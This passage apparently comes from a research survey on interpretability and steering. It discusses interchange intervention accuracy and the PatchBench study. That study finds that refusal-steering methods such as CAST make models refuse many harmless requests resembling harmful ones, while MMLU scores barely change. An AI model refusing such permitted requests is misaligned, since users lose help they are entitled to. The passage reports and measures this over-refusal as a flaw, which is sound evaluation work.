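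Features with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted the model's mistakes better on familiar inputs, which is some of the best evidence that the metric measures something real. But near the top of the scale, further gains in accuracy brought no better predictions. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Among features with similar patching scores, they would prefer those that predict mistakes better.

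The method requires a plausible program for the task, and it requires DAS to find the program's variables, which DAS may fail to do if they have a non-linear form. The method predicts only whether an answer is right, so two different programs could both predict this well if their variables tend to be wrong on the same prompts.

### Collateral damage from steering

Isolation also matters when people intervene on a model to change its behavior in deployment. Developers can use steering vectors to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and they usually check for side effects with a broad test such as MMLU. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such a check is enough.

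They collected 400 cases in which open models had given harmful answers, 50 for each of eight models. For each case, they generated 29 related requests: 19 harmful variants, five harmless requests with the same structure, and five harmless requests that reuse the same key words. One score is the percentage of harmful requests, including the original, that the steered model refuses. The other is the percentage of harmless requests that it does not refuse. The table shows four steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

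| Method | Harmful requests refused | Related harmless requests not refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

CAST adds its vector only when the activations match a chosen pattern. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points, but the steered model refused more than a quarter of related harmless requests, up from about 3 per cent before steering. In Gemma-3-4B, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.52 points and the score on harmless requests by 22 points. Exam questions about history or physics are so unlike dangerous requests that they rarely match the pattern, so MMLU hardly tests the cases where a selective method is likely to go wrong.

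Good isolation was possible in some models. With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.5 per cent of harmful requests and still accepted 94.2 per cent of harmless ones, although its MMLU accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The kind of mistake also varied. The harmless requests that Llama wrongly refused with AlphaSteer mostly shared the structure of a harmful request, and seldom shared only its vocabulary.

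Canesse and colleagues detected refusals with an automatic classifier, which agreed with human judges on 92.6 per cent of a sample of 202 responses. The harmless score counts only refusals, so a steered model that answered a harmless question badly, or with nonsense, would still get full marks for that answer. The real damage could therefore be greater than these figures show.
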